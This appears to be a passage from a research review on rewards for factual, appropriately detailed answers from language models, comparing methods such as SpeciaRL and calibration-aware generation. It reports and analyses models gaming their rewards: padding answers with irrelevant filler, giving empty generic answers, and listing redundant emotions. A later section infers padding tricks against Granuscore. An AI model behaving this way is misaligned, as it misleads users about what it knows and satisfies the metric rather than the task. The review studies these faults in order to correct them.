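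Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the opposite approach, removing anything the model does not know from its training examples. They split 3,468 human-written answers into claims. For each factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and Qwen3-4B, the model they planned to train, answered each one twice. They kept the claim if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79 percent of the factual claims passed.

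After ordinary fine-tuning on the unedited answers, a model was asked for biographies of 500 people, and Wikipedia supported only 36 percent of its claims. Training on the edited answers, which left out unfamiliar details, raised the figure to 56 percent. But the model then refused to write about 252 of the people, compared with 4 before, and the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Unfamiliar details in the examples seem to encourage false claims, but deleting them makes a model withhold a great deal. Becker and colleagues did not try replacing an unfamiliar detail with a coarser one.

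InFact's results show little direct sign of this damage. The original model had already been wrong in 84 percent of the mistakes that Cohen and colleagues examined, so training can have introduced only a small share of them. However, the model could also have declined questions whose answers it had forgotten. After structure tuning alone, the 8B model's share of correct answers on TriviaQA fell from 53.5 to 49.9 percent, and it is unclear whether the model had forgotten those answers or become too cautious to give them.

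A trainer could reduce the risk by checking that the model can recall the finer answer before training on it. The trainer could also update only some of the model's parameters. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between words, the model learned the question format but only 1 percent of the new facts. It still answered 93 percent of the questions about facts it already knew.

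### SpeciaRL and models that are too generic

The fault that Cohen and colleagues described is clearer in models that name objects in photographs. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba that accepts images, to name what it saw without a list of options. On photographs of cars and aircraft, 75 percent of its answers were correct but very broad, and only 4 percent were at least as specific as the label.

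They then took 64 answers to each photograph and kept the best. The share of broad answers fell to 25 percent, and almost no photograph was left with only wrong answers. Angheben and colleagues conclude that the model has the finer knowledge but rarely expresses it. That is partly right, but using the correct label to pick the best of 64 answers also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A model with a 5 percent chance of naming the right aircraft on each attempt would have a 96 percent chance of naming it at least once in 64 attempts.

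Their method, SpeciaRL, uses a language model as a judge to compare each answer with the label and place it in one of six categories, ordered from worst to best:

- wrong
- abstention
- generic, such as "dog" for a Samoyed
- less specific, meaning a close parent category, such as "warbler" for a golden-winged warbler
- specific, an exact match or a synonym
- more specific than the label

What they call specificity is granularity in this report's terms.

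The model gives ten answers to each photograph. Answers in the same category as the best one earn 1, and the others earn 0, except that an exact match always earns 1, even if another answer is finer than the label. For a photograph of a Samoyed, "dog" earns 1 if it is the best of the ten answers, but 0 if any of them says "Samoyed". GRPO already needs a group of answers to each question, so this comparison requires no extra sampling.

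The aim is to avoid penalizing a model for leaving out detail it cannot supply. But errors carry no penalty, so if one of the ten answers is correct at a finer level, "dog" gets no more reward than the wrong breed does. Abstaining is rewarded only if none of the ten answers is correct at any level. In the tests, the trained model never abstained.

### A moving standard compared with fixed rewards

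Angheben and colleagues trained SpeciaRL on 3,000 photographs of birds and tested it on other subjects. They also trained versions with a fixed reward for each category of answer. In all of these versions, an exact or finer answer earns 1 point. The table gives results on photographs of flowers, food and pets.

| Training reward | Exact or finer | Less specific | Generic | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
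| None (original model) | 39.5% | 4.3% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| Exact or finer only | 56.8% | 5.0% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| Also 0.75 for less specific | 67.5% | 5.6% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| Also 0.5 for generic | 64.7% | 5.1% | 17.7% | 12.6% |
| Also 0.25 for abstaining | 65.3% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Moving standard (SpeciaRL) | 69.0% | 5.1% | 10.7% | 15.2% |

Rewarding only exact answers produced the most errors and, among the trained versions, the fewest exact answers. Giving credit for coarser answers too improved both counts.

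The case for the moving standard over fixed credit is weaker. Angheben and colleagues prefer the moving standard because it has the best combined score for correctness and specificity, 0.883 compared with 0.878 for the reward that gives 0.5 to generic answers. But that fixed reward led to fewer errors. If we score the test answers with the same credits and subtract a penalty for each error, the model trained with the fixed reward scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.3 points.

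Chance may also explain the difference. The last two fixed rewards differ only in the credit for abstaining, and neither model trained with them abstained in the test, yet one got 12.6 percent wrong and the other 16.5 percent. That 3.9-point gap is larger than the 2.6-point gap between the moving standard and the better of the two, so establishing which reward is better would take several training runs with each.

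On the hardest photographs, which were of cars and aircraft, SpeciaRL reduced generic answers from 75 to 5 percent. Correctness, the share of answers that are not wrong, fell from 91.9 to 85.5 percent. The whole drop came from aircraft, where exact answers rose from 7 to 47 percent and wrong ones from 7 to 21 percent. On cars, wrong answers fell slightly, from 9 to 8 percent, and most answers were one level less specific than the label. Car labels include the year of manufacture, so these answers probably gave the make and model but not the year.

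The training also taught the model new facts about birds, as Angheben and colleagues accept, and didn't just make it readier to express what it already knew. On new photographs of birds, the trained model gave an exact or finer name 93 percent of the time, while the best of 64 answers from the original model did so only 59 percent of the time. The trained model also picked up odd habits, such as answering "Felis catus" for a cat. This sounds more precise but is no finer than "cat", and the judge correctly called it generic. Angheben and colleagues think the model may have learned this from being rewarded for the scientific names of birds.

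### How one lucky answer sets the standard

A moving standard based on the best answer treats one success in ten as proof that the model can do better. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of naming the right breed, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

In about two-thirds of such groups, then, the other answers can be judged against a guess that had only a one in ten chance of being right, and every "dog" earns nothing. A model with a 15 percent chance of giving the right day for Einstein's birthday would give it at least once in 80 percent of groups of ten answers. In those groups, "1879" would earn the same as a wrong date.

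Whether this makes guessing worthwhile depends on how the model already answers. Suppose the model always recognises a dog and has the same chance *q* of naming the right breed on each attempt. A breed guess earns *q* on average. If *m* of the other nine answers are breed guesses and the rest are "dog", a tenth answer of "dog" earns 1 only if all *m* guesses are wrong, so its expected reward is (1 − *q*)^*m*.

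With one other guess in the group, guessing has the higher expected reward only if *q* is above 50 percent. The threshold falls to about 28 percent with four other guesses and about 18 percent with nine. So the more often the model guesses, the less accurate its guesses need to be for training to encourage more guessing. This is unlikely to affect a model that usually says "dog", but it can affect one that usually names a breed or an exact date. Language models tend to give exact dates by default, so the moving standard looks better suited to photographs than to the birthdays in this report's main example.

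Larger groups should make lucky standards more common. When Angheben and colleagues increased the group size from 10 to 15 answers, errors did rise, from 15.2 to 19.0 percent. But generic answers also rose, from 10.7 to 22.2 percent, which more guessing cannot explain. The researchers suggest that the way GRPO forms its groups may be the cause.

One remedy would be to require at least three of the ten answers to reach a level before it became the standard. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would then set that standard by luck only 7 percent of the time, while a model with a 60 percent chance would still set it 99 percent of the time. The trainer could also penalize errors, as InFact does, so that a wrong breed would score below "dog" even when another answer had set a higher standard.

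### Related rewards for places and numbers

No later work appears to have trained a text model by rewarding short answers that give a date, place or number at different levels of granularity. In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh described InFact as the earlier training work most directly related to theirs. Several projects have used similar rewards to train models to identify where a photograph was taken, but most give credit for a wrong location close to the right one rather than for a correct but coarser answer.

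*GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that zooms in on a photograph and searches the web for clues to where it was taken. Its answer earns 4 points if the city is right, 2 if only the state or province is right and 1 if only the country is right. Compared with a reward for the city alone, this raised the share of correct cities from 75.0 to 79.5 percent on panoramas and from 69.0 to 72.3 percent on ordinary photographs. A likely reason is that GRPO can still learn from a group of answers when none names the right city, as long as some earn more points than others.

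The reward gives the model no reason to answer more coarsely when it is unsure. Wang and colleagues explain that if a photograph shows Los Angeles, "San Francisco" still earns credit for the right state. "California" would earn the same 2 points, so the model loses nothing by guessing a city. InFact's rule requires the whole answer to be true, so "San Francisco" would score −1 and "California" would earn a positive reward.

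Other rewards for locating photographs share this feature. *Recognition through Reasoning* (2025) gives partial credit when the country is right but the city is wrong. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) also considers the distance between the predicted and true coordinates, and gives no credit if the country is wrong. *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (2026) bases its location reward on distance. Rewards like these teach a model to guess close to the true location, which is useful for locating photographs, but readers still can't tell how much of the answer to trust.

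*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) describes a reward for numerical answers to mathematics problems that gives 4 points for the right answer and 1.5 for one within 10 percent of it. A missing or unreadable answer loses half a point, so the model does better to guess a plausible number than to decline. The reward also gives the model no reason to offer a range, which would be the coarser form of a number.

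*TaxonRL* (2026) trains a model to decide whether two photographs show the same species, and gives it extra reward for correctly working through the order, family and genus first. The model uses these coarser categories as steps in its reasoning but never gives one as its final answer.

Partial credit can also hold a model back. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers tasks where an answer must meet two requirements. If a model meets one of them much more often than both, rewarding partial success can make it settle for answers that meet only one. Rewarding only complete success can then teach both requirements faster. In SpeciaRL's comparison, however, rewarding only exact answers gave the worst results. The goals also differ, because a model that cannot tell a Samoyed from a similar breed should answer "dog", whereas one that can learn to meet both requirements should not settle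 for meeting one.

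## Rewarding truth, detail and relevance in long answers

InFact and SpeciaRL compare a short answer with a known correct one. A biography has no single correct version, so trainers usually check its atomic claims against web pages or an encyclopaedia and reward the model for precision, here the share of claims the evidence supports.

A model can raise its precision by getting more facts right, but also by making fewer claims, easier claims, or claims that have little to do with the question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would have 100 percent precision.

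Suppose somebody asks about the chemist Harold Urey, and a model could give any of these four answers (the numbers are invented).

| Answer | Claims | True claims | Precision | True claims about Urey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography with some errors | 20 | 14 | 70% | 14 |
| Shorter biography without errors | 12 | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| "Urey was a chemist" | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Lecture on chemistry that mentions Urey | 30 | 30 | 100% | 1 |

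Precision doesn't distinguish the last three. The lecture has the most true claims, and the biography with six errors has the most true claims about Urey. Most readers would probably want the shorter biography, but no single column ranks it above all the others.

### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore combined three measures. If an answer makes *T* claims and a web search supports *F* of them, the reward is

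*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

where *W* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The first term is almost the same as precision, but the added 1 slightly favours longer answers. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with 12 scores 0.92 and one with 30 scores 0.97. On average, another claim raises this term only if its chance of being right is higher than the term's current value. For an answer with 40 claims, 29 of them true, that threshold is 71 percent. Setting λ to 0.1 lowers it to 62 percent, so the model gains by including details it is less sure of. Obvious facts easily exceed the threshold, even if the user didn't ask for them.

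In the Urey example, suppose μ is 0.1 and the judge prefers the shorter biography, but not the lecture, to the original model's answer. Without the detail term, the biography scores 1.02 and the lecture 0.97. When the detail term is added with λ at 0.1, the lecture scores higher, at 1.31 to the biography's 1.28.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, first by supervised fine-tuning on its own most precise answers and then with GRPO. They tried several weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o picked the trained model's answer over the original model's, so 50 percent means no change.

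| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
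| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, a reward for precision did not make answers shorter or less detailed, as Chen and colleagues had warned it would. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, perhaps partly because of the added 1 in the formula. The win rate still fell to 43.5 percent, which they attribute to less relevant facts.

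A small reward for detail produced the highest precision but the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were true but less pertinent, so an evaluation based only on counting claims would have ranked it first.

Rewarding relevance as well as precision raised the win rate to 54.4 percent. Precision was 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and answers contained 23 percent more supported claims. This is the paper's main model, and its reward has no separate term for detail. With the heavier weight on detail, the model made 88 percent more supported claims than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7 percent.

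The relevance bonus of 0.1 is large enough to matter because GRPO compares answers to the same question, and among those the bonus counts about as much as 10 points of precision. The higher win rate is partly to be expected, since the model was trained on a judge's preferences, although a different and stronger judge did the final evaluation. No people checked the answers. On biographies, the main model's precision was only 47.1 percent, so more than half of its claims still lacked evidence.

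### Filler

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney, that it had few details about his work, and that it could provide information on immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, call true but irrelevant claims filler. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods for making models more factual, including the three-part reward. For each method that produced full-length answers, roughly two fifths of 490 biographies (between 178 and 223) contained filler.

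They also found that the three-part reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. In one answer, the model wrote that it might have no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then that garden designers plan gardens and take the climate into account. The answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. The relevance term could do little to discourage such filler, because an irrelevant answer loses at most 0.1.

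The model could have given a coarse but relevant answer by saying only that Suarez was a garden designer. Instead it moved to a broader subject, about which it could make many safe claims.

These results show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training made filler much more common. In the original Llama's biographies, an average of 1.4 of the 12.0 supported claims were irrelevant, compared with 1.1 of 10.1 after training with the three-part reward. On more general factual requests, the average number of irrelevant supported claims rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4.

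The counts are probably also too high, because a language model decided which claims were relevant. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand. When the two agreed, they confirmed 99 percent of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55 percent of its "irrelevant" ones.

### What a fair comparison found

None of the five methods fully matched its published results. On a common set of tests, none of them clearly improved on the original Llama. Precision on biographies was 35.1 percent before training and 34.2 percent after training with the three-part reward.

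That reward produced only one significant gain, in the F1 score for biographies, calculated after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. F1 combines precision with recall, which here is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 20 and capped at 1. The score rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but the gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the target to 23.

This is weak evidence against the three-part reward, because Amatya and colleagues trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and updated only a small set of added parameters. They predicted beforehand that the gain would be far below the published one. A full-length run might do much better.

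Their findings about measurement are more convincing. When they checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that produced long answers, so the choice of evidence mattered more in these tests than the choice of training method. A true claim that the search fails to confirm counts as an error, so training can discourage a model from mentioning correct facts that are hard to find.

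Another of the five methods, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4 percent. But its answers contained only 0.4 supported claims on average, and their length had fallen from 274 words to 3. Amatya and colleagues say its reward favors short answers because it accepts an answer that is only part of the reference answer. However, the model was already writing three-word biographies after supervised fine-tuning on short answers, before it received any reward, so those short answers are a more likely cause than the reward.

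### All-or-nothing rewards

Stricter rewards give clearer evidence that a model can learn to say less. Some trainers give a long answer 1 point if it contains no errors and 0 otherwise. If a model is 95 percent likely to be right about each of 20 independent claims, the answer has a 36 percent chance of earning the point. Each added claim that is less than certain lowers the expected reward, however useful the claim would be.

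*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this kind. A checker model compares the answer with web pages and gives it a reward of 1 unless it finds a contradiction. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, training reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims.

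The reward itself did not encourage the model to keep correct claims. A separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model did. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers. When they instead rewarded the share of supported claims, the model tended towards irrelevant facts and "trivially true statements". Its score on a general test of answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward.

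Another option is to penalise thin answers directly. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an all-or-nothing reward combined with a penalty that depends on how relevant and informative an answer is.

### Checklists of what an answer should cover

A general reward for detail doesn't specify which details the person needs. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models write a checklist of required and optional points for each question. They compared checklist-based rewards with an all-or-nothing reward and with a version of the three-part reward that replaced precision with the all-or-nothing score. The results for Qwen3-4B were as follows.

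| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| All-or-nothing | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| All-or-nothing, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| All-or-nothing, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward made answers safer but less complete. Rewarding detail and relevance brought back the claims but did not fully restore the missing content. The checklist alone produced the most complete answers and the most errors. Combining all three signals modestly improved on the original model in both respects.

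On a second model, a version of Llama trained to reason, the all-or-nothing reward cut the number of claims from 19.4 to 8.6. Adding detail and relevance to the reward raised the number only to 8.9. This may be because going from 8 supported sentences to 16 adds about 0.06 to the reward, while a single unsupported sentence subtracts a full point. In early runs, the answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones.

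Despite these averages, every trained version of Qwen3-4B did worse than the original on both measures when writing biographies without any documents. This matters for models that answer from memory. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores on this test to the model's limited knowledge of the people, which a checklist cannot supply.

A checklist may encourage a model to guess. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes this tendency in the model's predecessor, which was trained mainly with checklists. Once its scores on the common items stopped improving, the predecessor added rarer clinical details for small gains, which increased the risk of false claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes tying the reward to verified facts that the original model already expresses, which would reduce the incentive to supply details the model never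 learned.

### Calibration-aware generation

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses supervised examples instead of a reward. Its method, calibration-aware generation, lets a model consider doubtful facts while it reasons but trains it to leave them out of the final answer.

Each example starts with a model's written reasoning and its answer to a question. A program splits each step of the reasoning into claims and checks them with a web search. It labels the step reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only facts from reliable steps. In a check of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8 to 79.8 percent, and 96 percent of the rewritten answers added no new information.

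The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer. It has no search results when it answers a new question, so it has to estimate which steps are reliable without them. For smaller models, the researchers added a second stage in which a larger trained model corrects the smaller model's word choices as the smaller model generates its answer.

They compared this with training to abstain, the three-part reward and the all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues. The table gives averages over five sets of questions.

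| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: precision | Recall | F1 | Qwen3-8B: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Abstention | 26.7 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| Three-part reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Calibration-aware examples | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
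| The same, with the second stage | | | | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |

Abstention did badly because it discards a whole answer when only some of its claims are doubtful. Calibration-aware generation had the best F1 score on both models. On Qwen3-8B it lost some recall but gained more precision, and the second stage recovered part of the lost recall.

The two rewards did surprisingly little for precision here. Chen and colleagues reported that their reward raised precision by 23.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B, while Luo and colleagues' version of it gained only 0.1. The all-or-nothing reward also did far better in its own paper, where it reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 percent. The training and test conditions differed, so both sets of results could be right. But the comparison shows an advantage only over these reruns, which may not reflect the rewards at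 their best.

The recall figures also leave out some lost detail. The trained Qwen models wrote final answers that were 56 to 63 percent shorter, yet recall fell by only a few points. Recall stops rising once an answer reaches the target number of supported claims, which Luo and colleagues set at the median for all the models' answers. A long answer can therefore lose true claims above the target without lowering its recall.

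Two further tests suggest that the reliability labels affect the model's answers. On biographies, training raised the F1 score of Qwen3-14B from 43.5 to 54.7. The score reached only 48.1 when the training examples had rewritten answers but no labels, and 46.5 when they had labels but kept the original answers. The researchers also reversed some of the labels while a trained model was answering. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answer longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made it shorter.

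### What counting claims leaves out

Suppose a biography of Einstein makes ten claims, eight of them true, and one of the false ones is that he was born on 10 March 1879. The first term of the three-part reward is 8/11, or 0.73. Deleting the false date raises it to 0.80, and replacing the date with "1879" raises it to 0.82. But replacing it with any other true claim, such as "Ulm is a city in Germany", also gives 0.82. Giving the year therefore gets a slightly higher reward than saying nothing, but no higher than filler unless the judge detects the difference.

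An all-or-nothing reward gives the model even less reason to name the year, because the year may also be wrong and deleting the claim is always at least as safe. A checklist could reward giving only the year if it listed the year and the full date as separate points. If it has a single point for "date of birth", the judge has to decide whether the year is enough.

Calibration-aware generation comes closest to coarsening. GPT-5 receives instructions to "downweight, soften, or omit" information from unreliable steps, so it may sometimes replace a doubtful date with a year. But the instructions do not require the most specific version that the model can support, and precision and recall do not show whether GPT-5 softened a detail or removed it. The method also labels whole steps of reasoning, so a wrong day can make a step count as unreliable even if the year is right.

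## How these rewards can favour vagueness, and what guards against it

A model can avoid false statements by saying very little, as Meena's developers demonstrated with a chatbot that answered only "ok" and "I don't know". When a reward gives credit for correct but coarser answers, a model can do this more subtly, for example by always answering "an author" when asked who wrote a book. Researchers have already found some forms of this vagueness in trained models. Others follow from how the rewards work, but nobody seems to have reported them from a training run.

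### Safe generalities

Ellinger and Groh compared their models with stock answers that were almost certain to be true. They wrote one fixed sentence for each of the four question types they had held back from training: a book "was written by an author", a person "was married to someone", a company "is owned by an entity" and a musician "is represented by a record label". Under the ranking described earlier, a model beats the stock answer only if its own answer is correct and more informative.

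| Percentage of answers | Beat the stock answer before fine-tuning | Beat it after | Tied with it after | Lost to it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 7 | 33 | 5 | 62 |
| Ministral | 12 | 34 | 2 | 64 |
| Qwen | 20 | 33 | 19 | 48 |
| Gemma | 25 | 32 | 4 | 64 |

The stock answers beat every model more often than they lost to it, before and after fine-tuning. If a trainer used this ranking as a reward, a model could outscore all of these versions by answering "an author" every time. That is an inference, because Ellinger and Groh used the ranking only to evaluate answers.

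The ties are direct evidence of vagueness. Before fine-tuning there were none, so a correct answer almost always said more than the stock one. Afterwards, 19 percent of Qwen's answers were correct but no finer than "an author". Fine-tuning had raised Qwen's share of correct answers from 20 to 53 percent, so more than half of that gain came from answers that said no more than the stock one. In a small human check, correctness also rose more than usefulness. Of 68 pairs, an annotator marked 31 fine-tuned answers correct, compared with 14 of the originals, but the fine-tuned answer ranked higher in only 16 pairs and the original in 11.

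Ellinger and Groh also compared the models with a program that always says "I don't know". Fine-tuned Qwen beat the program on 53 percent of questions and lost on 44 percent, the best result of the four models. A developer who looked only at this comparison would pick Qwen without noticing its empty answers.

The obvious remedy is to reward only the information an answer adds to the question. "Who wrote this book?" already implies that the answer is an author, so the starting range should be all authors, not all people. On a logarithmic scale, "an author" then scores 0, the same as "I don't know".

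InFact's reward has no such zero point. If a hierarchy's third level were "an author", that answer would always earn 0.58, and naming the author would have a higher expected reward only if the model were more than 79 percent likely to be right. Yona and colleagues found such trivial levels in GRANOLA-EQ when they checked it by hand.

### Claims that are true but empty

A stock phrase is easy to recognise, but a model can also make up an empty statement to fit the question. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, the rewriter that Jiang and colleagues trained wrote, at the "confident" level, that he was born on a day "that is not a typical or common birthdate". It is hard to think of evidence that would refute this. "The 1990s" would also have been safer than the exact date, while still giving the reader some information about when he was born.

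Jiang and colleagues describe a claim by the set of possible worlds in which it would be true. This set is small for a precise claim, larger for a coarse one, and includes every world for a refusal. An empty claim is also true in every world, so a reward should treat it as a refusal even though it is worded as an answer.

Their own measure of information might reward an odd remark about untypical birthdates, because it gives higher scores to claims that are harder to predict from the question. Counting the dates that a claim rules out would be more reliable. For dates and places, a trainer can avoid the problem by accepting only answers at the levels of a fixed hierarchy.

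The Díaz example comes from a short table of illustrations, so it shows that the fault can occur but not how often. The rewriter also learned from examples rather than a reward. A reward might make the fault more common if its judge followed Jiang and colleagues' grading instructions, under which "Somebody wrote it" counts as correct.

### Judges that prefer vague answers

Many trainers use a model instead of human judges to score answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that these models rate vague answers too highly. The study used pairs of answers to 100 questions, mostly about language technology, in which one answer made a few specific claims and the other made many general ones. In the paper's example, about exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague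 one says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being".

Three people judged each pair, and four reward models disagreed with the majority's choice on more than half of the pairs, about as often as random guessing would. Three general-purpose models used as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also chose vague answers more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so the people who labelled the training data may have marked them down less often.

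They did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the study does not show that preference training makes chatbots vague. The vague answers in the study also made more claims than the specific ones, and the judges may have liked the breadth.

As a remedy, they added training pairs that labelled an answer as worse if it was vague or had another of the faults they studied. Averaged over five faults, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the models did about as well as before on a general test. But a reward model that has learned to mark down every vague answer would also mark down a model that answers "1879" because it doesn't know the day. People have a similar bias: Yaniv and Foster's participants preferred a narrow wrong range to a wide correct one. A preference for detail is safe only when choosing among answers that a separate check has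 found to be correct.

### Listing every possibility

A model can also improve its chances by naming several answers at once. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, observed this in a model that watches a video and names, in its own words, the emotions a person shows. They trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward based on emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotion words. The scoring merged synonyms, so repeating an emotion in other words did not lower the reward, while each additional emotion might match the reference. The model learned to give long lists full of redundant words.

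Lian and colleagues tried three penalties that reduce the reward when the model gives more emotions than the reference contains. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of words the model gives and *r* is the number in the reference. The example uses *r* = 3 and *n* = 6.

| Penalty | The reward is multiplied by | In the example | Test score | Long lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 | Yes |
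| Logarithmic | log *r* / log *n* | 0.61 | 68.05 | No |
| Proportional | *r* / *n* | 0.50 | 67.79 | No |
| Strictest | 1 / (*n* − *r* + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | No |

All three penalties stopped the long lists and lowered the score by less than one point. The true drop may be smaller, because the test used the same kind of scoring that the model had learned to exploit. The strictest penalty made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. The logarithmic penalty is also flawed, because when the reference is a single word, log *r* is 0 and any longer answer earns nothing.

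InFact's longer answers may have a similar cause. For dates and places, though, a short list can be a good coarse answer. On Ellinger and Groh's scale, naming three possible cities out of 1,092 gives 0.84 of the information in naming one, slightly more than naming the region does. Ellinger and Groh treat "either A or B" answers as impossible to evaluate, although they accept that such answers can be useful. A better rule would count the options and score the list as a set, so that a longer list gets less credit.

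### Gaming Granuscore

No one appears to have used Granuscore as a reward yet, so its weaknesses in training can only be inferred. They are easy to predict because Ellinger and colleagues describe exactly how the program computes the score.

Suppose a trainer rewards high scores, which indicate coarse answers, whenever a model is unsure. The model could earn the maximum of 100 with a sentence like "It was then", which contains no noun phrase once the program has removed common words. This is worse than "I don't know", because the reader can't tell that the model doesn't know the answer.

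The model could also keep its guess and pad the sentence with general phrases. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, the average of the scores of its two noun phrases. Adding two phrases that each score 90, such as "a person" and "a place", would raise the average to about 60. The padded sentence would then rate as coarser than the one with "the United States", which scores 55, even though the padded sentence still names San Diego. For longer texts, the program ignores the coarsest fifth of the sentences, but this does not help when the padding is in the same sentence as the guess.

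A reward for low scores would have the opposite problem. The model could make "the United States" look finer by adding adjectives and the names of other people and places that would not help the person asking.

A trainer can close most of these loopholes by scoring only the phrase that answers the question and treating an answer without one as an abstention. The trainer would still need to check separately whether the answer is true. This use of Granuscore makes most sense for answers that have no ready-made hierarchy, such as occupations.

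### What "1879" leaves unsaid

A coarse answer can be correct and informative and still mislead the reader about what the model knows. In Grice's example of the friend in the South of France, the listener can work out in four steps that the speaker does not know the town:

1. The answer is less precise than I need.
2. The speaker knows that, and is trying to help.
3. A helpful speaker who knew the town would have named it.
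4. So the speaker does not know it.

The reasoning often fails at the first step with "1879", because many people need only the year. It can also fail at the third step, because developers train chatbots to be brief.

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) gives a formula that makes the ambiguity clear. It divides the number of facts that a speaker knows and states by the number that the speaker either states or knows but has not yet shared. A result of 1 means that the listener can recover everything the speaker knows. When a model gives only "1879" as Einstein's date of birth, the result is 1/3 if it also knows the month and day and 1 if it knows only the year, though the reader sees the same answer in both cases.

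The simplest solution is for the model to say which details it is unsure of, as in "1879, but I don't know the day". If it is also unsure of the year, it needs to hedge the year in a way that reflects how confident it is.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to give such hedges in two stages. In the first, the model attaches a confidence score to each sentence it writes. The researchers sample several answers to estimate how consistently the model makes each statement, and they reward the model when its scores match this consistency. They also reward correctness, so that the model doesn't become less accurate as it learns to express uncertainty.

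They also ask the model to predict what share of its scores will match. If the prediction is *F* and the true share is *G*, they calculate

*Z* = 1 − (*F* − *G*)²

When an answer's scores match better than the group's average, the method multiplies that part of its advantage over the group by 1 + *Z*. The multiplier is 2 for a perfect prediction and 1.84 for a prediction of 0.9 when the true share is 0.5. Answers below the average get no multiplier. This extra signal improved training results by up to 63 percent over ordinary reinforcement learning.

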